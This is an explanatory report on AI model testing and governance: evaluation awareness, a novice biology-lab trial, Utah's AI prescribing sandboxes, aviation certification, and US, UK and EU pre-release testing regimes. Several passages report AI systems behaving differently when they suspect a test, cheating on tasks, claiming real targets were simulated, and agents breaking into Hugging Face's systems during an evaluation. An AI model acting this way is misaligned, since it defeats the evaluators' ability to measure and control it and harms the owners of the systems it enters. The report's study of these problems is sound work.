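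Testers should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and look into any large gap. This should catch a badly hosted model. But if testers look for mistakes only when their results differ from the developer's, they will tend to end up agreeing with the developer, so they should look just as hard when the scores match.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a precise, reproducible score may poorly predict a model's behaviour in use if the model acts differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent cheats, because a model can behave well for the length of a test.

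Leading models now consider almost routinely whether they are being tested. UK AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without believing it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does.

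Anthropic has a narrower measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company examined records of its automated behaviour audits with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know the audit results may be off but can't correct them.

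One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative. The 34% is also an unreliable measure of how often the model would cheat in real use, because it may have suspected a test even without the added line.

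Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as in the 2026 incidents, when models wrote that real targets were simulated. A test score may therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model thinks the testers want.

If a model mentions that it may be in a test, NAAIMES asks testers to report this beside the score and discuss how it might have affected the result. A model could also notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still looking for ways to measure this unstated awareness.

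### A trial with people

A model's effects are even harder to predict when they depend on what people do with its answers. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, and governments and AI companies worried that the models might help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern in a real laboratory.

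The study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

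Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

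Benchmark scores alone could not have produced that estimate, because benchmarks don't involve novices. Experts write the questions and can often spot a wrong answer. The novices often could not, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. In one of the core tasks, the models frequently suggested the wrong materials. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

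The trial's main weakness is its low precision. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The results therefore make a very large average effect unlikely for those novices and those models, which are now several generations old, but they do not show that AI gave no help. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and set the steps as separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether a novice could manage the whole project alone.

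A field trial is also slow. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory and nearly six more months to reach publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the eight weeks were over. Laboratories can run benchmarks on each new model and save human trials for questions that depend on people.

### Ruling systems out

If scores are noisy, vary between laboratories and may not carry over to real use, one can object that no such test justifies putting a system into service. For rare failures, the arithmetic alone supports this objection. When a model commits no serious violation in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is roughly 3/*n*. A clean record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures a day for a system that handles 100,000 tasks a day. Even this limit assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones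 and that the model behaves the same way on both.

Tests can still rule systems out, even though a thousand clean runs can't prove that an agent will never attack a stranger's computer. One run in which it does so unprompted is enough to prove that it can. The agent's belief that everything was simulated is a weak reason to dismiss that result. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models they studied gave invalid reasons for that belief, and they recommend still treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure. Similarly, a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was unsuitable.

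Rejecting a system because it failed a test can also be a mistake. The task may have had no legitimate solution, the hosting company may have run a degraded copy of the model, or the grader may have misread the answer. Someone should read the record of the run before rejecting the system.

Ruling out bad systems still leaves open what to do with the rest. The missing evidence about those has to come from use, ideally in stages and under supervision. France's testing institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. For a decision to deploy, that means agreeing on what result would count as a failure before the test starts, when nobody knows whether the model they hope to use will fail.

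## Supervised trials in real settings

Medical researchers have long given people new drugs while some of the harms are still unknown. They start with a few people and include more only if the drug appears safe in that group. Several governments now run similar trials of AI, usually with fewer cases and often with nothing to compare the results against.

### How a drug reaches patients

After laboratory and animal tests, a drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to roughly 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and gradually raise the dose. They learn how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and can detect harms that are common or appear quickly. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients who have the disease, to help choose a dose and get a first idea of whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred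 to a few thousand patients, whom researchers randomly assign to receive either the drug or a placebo or the standard treatment. They need this comparison because many patients get better or worse whatever they take.

The company running a trial can stop it, and so can the regulator or the ethics committee that approved it. Large trials often also have a data monitoring committee of outside experts, who see the results as they come in, while the doctors and patients don't know who received what. The committee follows rules written before the trial began, and can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that the comparison group should have it too.

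Even a large phase 3 trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose 1,500 patients receive a drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that even one case appears during the trial is about 14%. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and many end before slow harms develop, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

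### What a clean record rules out

The 3/*n* limit for a model with no violations in *n* test runs applies equally to patients. Suppose each case has the same chance *p* of going wrong and the cases are independent. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean cases rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases. One failure in the first 100 would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

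The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If patients who have a bad reaction delete the app without reporting it, the record shows no failures and the calculation is wrong.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. The company, Nolla Health, operates in the state's regulatory sandbox under rules Utah has relaxed for it. Adults can sign up from $4.99 a month, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). They fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

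The AI can choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, the AI must block them or refer them to a doctor, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that stage, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample, while the state and the company describe checks on 10% of prescriptions each month. The state and the company also promise that a doctor will review every case involving a side effect.

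By the rule of three, having no failures in the first 500 patients would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 60 in 10,000. That rate might be acceptable if a failure means a sore face for a week, but it would be much too high if a failure means a missed skin cancer. Utah deals with the worst mistakes mainly by excluding the drugs and patients for which they are most likely, which probably does more for safety than 500 cases without a failure could.

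To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events, and at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors. With 100 cases, the agreement target is only a rough test. An AI with five disagreements would pass, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would still have about a one in five chance of missing the target through bad luck.

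Agreement between the doctors and the AI is also an imperfect measure of safety. In the first stage, doctors judge a prescription before anyone knows how the patient's skin will react, and a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. A drug trial's monitoring committee would normally have no such tie to the company. Utah partly compensates by having independent auditors and academic health organisations examine the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed.

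Sampling in the last stage makes problems easier to miss. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are faulty. A random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Faulty prescriptions outside the sample will be found only if a patient or pharmacist notices them. Nolla must report a serious adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, after which doctors go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

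The three stages include no comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would have with a dermatologist, or with no treatment because the wait was too long. Nolla could find out by randomly assigning some willing patients to an ordinary online appointment, as a phase 3 trial would.

Nolla gets 12 months of relief from particular state rules, and the state may extend this twice. The relief is not an endorsement or approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company. All other laws still apply, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is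 a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had already signalled that it did not plan to intervene in an earlier Utah pilot, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Public schemes in Europe and Singapore

Utah's scheme is unusual because it sets a rule aside so that a company can serve paying customers. Four public schemes elsewhere offer other kinds of trial, and only one gives the results definite legal weight.

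| Scheme | What enters | Who supervises | What the participant leaves with | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Testing and Experimentation Facilities | AI products that already work in the laboratory | The facility's staff | Test results and advice | None by itself |
| Sandboxes under Article 57 of the EU AI Act | AI systems not yet on the market | A national authority | Written proof of the work and an exit report | Certifiers and inspectors must take it into account |
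| AI Airlock (UK) | AI medical devices that raise unsettled regulatory questions | The medicines regulator | A better understanding of how the rules apply | None by itself |
| Singapore's assurance pilots | Generative AI applications meant for real use | An outside testing firm | Test results | None |

The EU's facilities opened in 2023 and cover farming, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission and national governments share the cost of more than €220 million over five years. Each facility is a network of sites in several countries, where the maker of a weeding robot, for instance, can try it in real fields. The facilities are intended mainly for small companies, some of which get services at a discount. Because companies come as customers, a facility can tell them that a product works badly but can't keep it off the market.

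National authorities have that power in the sandboxes that Article 57 requires. Each EU country must set up at least one, alone or with other countries. The deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year moved it to 2 August 2027. A company and the authority first agree on a plan for developing and testing the system, which can include tests in real conditions. If the authority finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce, it can suspend the work. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The company still has to go through certification afterward, but the exit report should speed this up.

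Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in April 2024 to see where its rules fit AI badly. It accepted four of 36 applicants for the pilot and seven of 51 for the second phase, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *UK Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency AI Airlock Sandbox* (2026). Eleven products in two years are enough to uncover problems with a rule but far too few to estimate how often AI devices fail.

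The second phase, described in MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, ran until March 2026 and examined three areas of difficulty, partly through workshops where experts worked through simulated cases. One of the technologies was a tool that writes clinical notes. The work showed that devices without guardrails can start performing functions their makers did not design. This matters legally because a regulator assesses a device for its intended use. A note-writing program that begins to suggest diagnoses is performing a riskier function than the one its maker described.

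In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer and regulator agree in advance on how the manufacturer may update a device without a new review. Another finding was that the limits in such a plan should depend on what matters clinically, because a two-point drop in accuracy may be harmless in one device and dangerous in another.

These findings are not binding. When the MHRA published its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), it stated that the report is not formal guidance. The MHRA passes the lessons to a national commission on AI in health care, which the Health Research Authority's *Why we’re engaging with the AI Airlock* describes as an advisory body without statutory powers. A problem that a company met in 2024 may therefore take years to lead to a change in the rules.

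Singapore's pilot, which began in February 2025, was less formal. The AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. The organisations often lacked suitable test data and had to create it. Testers also found that checking only the final answer could be insufficient. If an application retrieves documents and then summarises them, an error in the summary may come from either step, so testers need to inspect both. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox that included AI agents.

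### Promotion and safety

Sandboxes can look like a way for governments to help companies sell things. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* encourages this suspicion by describing the state's sandbox as "designed to clear regulatory hurdles and provide support for companies". Nolla may not imply that Utah endorses its product, but it may make factual statements, and it is excellent advertising to be the first AI that a state has authorised to issue new prescriptions. Press coverage can also suggest an endorsement that the state has not given. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla had received "regulatory approval", although the agreement says the opposite.

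The objection applies less well to the AI Airlock. Its participants gain some prestige but no permission to sell anything, and the regulator published unflattering findings about AI devices. Singapore's testers likewise reported how hard it was to test the products properly. Organisers seeking only publicity would have had little reason to report these problems.

Utah's earlier pilot is a better test of the objection, because the state had to respond to critics while the pilot was running. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the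 state to suspend the pilot.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. The board's role is advisory, so it could not overrule the state, as an ethics committee in a drug trial could have.

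Results from the first five months were mixed. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. A 91% rate would fall short of the 95% Utah later required of Nolla. But the State of Utah reported in slides for the board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, that most disagreements carried mild risks, and that the AI generally erred on the side of caution.

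If two good doctors agree only 91% of the time, even an excellent AI will struggle to exceed that rate, and a fixed target of 95% would reward it for imitating whichever doctor is checking. In Nolla's first stage, two doctors independently review each prescription, so Utah can measure how often they agree with each other and judge the AI against that rate.

Utah also tightened the Doctronic pilot. It began an independent check of the company's data and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The pilot could originally advance once Doctronic had processed 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is a major improvement because the lists in Utah's refill pilots run to as many as 200 drugs, and 250 renewals spread evenly over such a list would be about one per drug. If a group has 250 cases without an error, the rule of three puts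 the upper limit on that group's error rate at 1.2%.

The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office to discuss proposed pilots. So the sandbox became safer, but much of the pressure to change it came from doctors whom the state had not consulted before the launch. Utah also publishes its agreements, which helped because outsiders could see exactly what the companies had promised.

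People still disagree about how safe such a pilot needs to be. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that prescription renewals are not low-risk paperwork, because a doctor may need to notice an overdue blood test or a new drug that interacts with the old one. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce counters that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, without looking closely at recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. Both can be right, and Utah could compare the AI with ordinary practice by having the same independent reviewers check the AI's renewals and a random sample of ordinary ones, without telling them which are which.

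## Who tests a model before release and what the result decides

Utah specified in writing which results would let its prescribing AI move to the next stage. No American law sets such conditions for releasing the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, let government testers try many of them before release, but the consequences of a bad result are largely negotiated. In aviation, a test result has a definite legal effect, though that system can also fail badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

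### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

A manufacturer can't deliver a new model of airliner to American airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, the legal finding that the design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply. If the design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

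The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, a ground test or a flight test. One rule requires the structure to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. To show this, the manufacturer might propose bending a full-size wing in a test rig. The FAA agrees to the method before the test, so nobody can choose an easier one after seeing the result.

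Before an important test, inspectors check that the wing in the rig matches the drawings. FAA staff or approved delegates witness the test, and FAA pilots later fly the aircraft. If the wing breaks too early, the company has to redesign it or show in another acceptable way that it is strong enough. The FAA issues the certificate only when the design has been found to comply with every rule. The certificate covers only that design, so later changes also need approval.

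AI testing has weak versions of some of these steps and lacks others entirely. Testers often receive an earlier version of a model than the one the company releases, and there is no public list of rules that a model has to meet.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA's certification service has roughly 1,300 people, far too few to check every calculation for every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has estimated that the FAA delegates more than 90% of certification activities. Under rules from 2005, the FAA can authorise a whole company unit, and the company selects and pays the employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf.

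Delegation makes sense for routine items, since the company's engineers know the design best and the rules are settled. It worked much worse for MCAS, new software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

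A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments before approving the design. During development, Boeing had increased the software's control over the aircraft's tail from 0.6 degrees of movement to 2.5, but key safety documents did not reflect the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did their own detailed analysis of MCAS only after the first crash.

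The House transportation committee's 2020 report was harsher about the delegates, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Delegates knew of this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded reported undue pressure. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of around 1,500 people, or about 33 people each.

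In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual delegates. It also barred the FAA from delegating critical design features until it had reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots would react. Congress thus kept delegation for routine work and restricted it for new and dangerous features. AI testing has less routine work to delegate, because testers most want to know whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not.

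### What American developers hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US centre in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, the two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the administration's priorities.

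Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after public release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers see what a model could do for an attacker. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total is a poor measure of how thorough they were, because an evaluation could be a week of automated questions or a long attempt to break a model's safeguards.

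CAISI has published very few of these results. In late 2024 its predecessor and UK AISI released joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By late August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of three models, all Chinese. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and gives 95% confidence intervals. Results in that form would be just as useful to a bank choosing between American models.

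A bad result has no fixed consequence under the agreements. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". A developer that learns its model is dangerously good at hacking can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release, or proceed as planned. Most developers would probably act on a serious warning, if only to avoid blame later. But CAISI, unlike the FAA, has no certificate it can withhold.

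### June 2026

The White House came close to creating one on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

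The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Five senators gave these dates in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They wrote that the department first cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

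Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The wider release followed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this sequence as licensing without a law. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) likewise describes a "voluntary" review backed by the threat of export controls. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the White House denied having approved or disapproved the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process very productive.

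The denial may be legally accurate, but a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its main products overnight would find it hard to refuse a request. So the United States already had a way to hold back a model, but developers could not read the standard or appeal to a set procedure. According to Axios' source, an agreed scale of jailbreak severity might have made the export controls unnecessary.

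Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration finalised its testing framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. It did not publish the framework. In September the White House announced an accord with developers, and it then gave them until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

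### Access in Britain and legal power in the EU

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. It has tested unreleased models from the leading American companies, and it gives its findings to the developer. It does not certify models and cannot stop a release. It publishes much more than its American counterpart, including the unflattering account of its own July test. But a developer that disliked the publicity could stop sending models, and the institute would have no legal remedy.

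The EU AI Office has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could spread across the EU. It can demand access through the model's ordinary software interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an offence.

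A developer may put a model on the EU market without the Office testing or approving it first. The first official European test may therefore come when millions of people are already using the model, and by then a recall would be of little use for an open-weight model.

### Money and staff

Axios reported in July 2026 that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the 2025 Action Plan. UK AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so Britain was spending several times as much as the United States on similar work. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them write guidance or promote European AI. It also planned to spend about €9 million on outside technical help with safety.

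Staff may be harder to find than money. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. An understaffed tester depends on the developer to explain the model, choose the settings and interpret odd results, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

### Who should do the testing

A government could run the tests in its own laboratory. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department do this, with mandatory testing before release for models above a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. State testers can use classified information and don't need the developer's business. But government laboratories are slow to hire and answer to politicians, who may favour particular developers.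 The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the decisions, but the assessment would add a step before each one.

Governments could also license private testers, as they license auditors. Private firms can pay more and expand faster, and some already do related work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test that the company Scale built to help agencies judge models. But a developer that chooses its own tester will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and testers who want repeat business will know this. A regulator could remove most of that temptation by assigning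 testers to developers and collecting the fees itself.

The third design is an industry body under government supervision. In American finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers, inspects them and fines them. Its members pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Such a body has good access to expertise, but two or three of the about five frontier developers could control an AI equivalent. No single firm dominates FINRA because it oversees more than 3,000 of them.

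That small number also weakens the case for a new market of private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which reviewed a proposed federal framework in June 2026, argued that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at the current scale. I would add that private firms need several customers to survive, and with only five available, each would have a great deal of influence over the firms testing its models.

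### The three bills in Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September 2026. In early December, three proposals dealt directly with testing frontier models, but none is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

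| Proposal | Who would test | What a developer would need for release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Revised text from Rep. Lori Trahan; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | New Senate bill from Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Discussion draft in the House |

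The FRONTIER Act has changed most. According to a supporter's article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June draft would have had licensed private organisations test the products themselves against a level of acceptable risk set by CAISI. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, more than six times its budget. Developers objected to the auditing and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

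The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would check that the developer followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design because the methods can change without a new law. However, a developer could follow an adequate framework and still produce a dangerous model if the framework's tests miss the danger. The FAA also approves an aircraft manufacturer's test plan, but it observes physical tests as well, such as bending the wing.

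The July bill, H.R. 9925, was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending. It would stop states from passing new laws on some of the subjects it covers. Trahan's revision drops that restriction on stronger state laws, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act comes closest to aircraft certification, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had also called in September for independent monitors within AI companies.

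The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research done by AI systems. The sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, promise civil penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the bill's biggest problem.

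All three proposals also face a nearer deadline, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Should approval be binding?

Developers worry most about delay. The June order's 30-day period was reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both periods are short compared with aviation, where an application for a new airliner's certificate stays valid for five years, but developers release new models every few months. Testers could start with earlier versions and then do a shorter check of the final one. A known wait is also easier to plan for than an order that takes effect within hours. The five senators feared that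 customers may switch to Chinese models if they can't predict whether an American one will stay available.

A more serious weakness is that approval at release comes late. Chatham House points out that it does not slow development, since the company already has the model. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, which a rule about public release would not have covered. Tests before internal use would address this, though they would involve the government much more in the companies' daily work.

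A legal power to approve models is of little use without enough people to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that under the framework it reviewed, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish the evaluation by the deadline. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each evaluation occupies a team for six weeks. That is 120 weeks of work a year, enough for about two and a half teams. But if three models arrive in the same month, two teams can't finish all three in time, and one model is released untested. Without the deadline, models would have to wait for a free team. Congress would therefore have to fund enough teams for the busiest months and pay for some idle capacity in the others.

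Testers will also pass some dangerous models and block some safe ones. Suppose five models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. That is a good reason for a quick second test and a right of appeal. The senators asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence or seek reconsideration.

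Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate in September to have government set the standards and to make independent evaluation mandatory. That would keep companies from writing their own rules, but companies can also capture the people who check them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required annual GAO reports on whether the auditors remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those reports would help Congress notice capture, though the 737 MAX inquiries suggest that Congress should also ask testers in confidence whether anyone is pressuring them.

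Politicians can also abuse the power. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it imposed the export controls. It accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested. It wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction. A written standard would make favouritism easier to prove. Under the June order, a single NSA official both sets the threshold and applies it, which makes errors and favouritism harder to catch.

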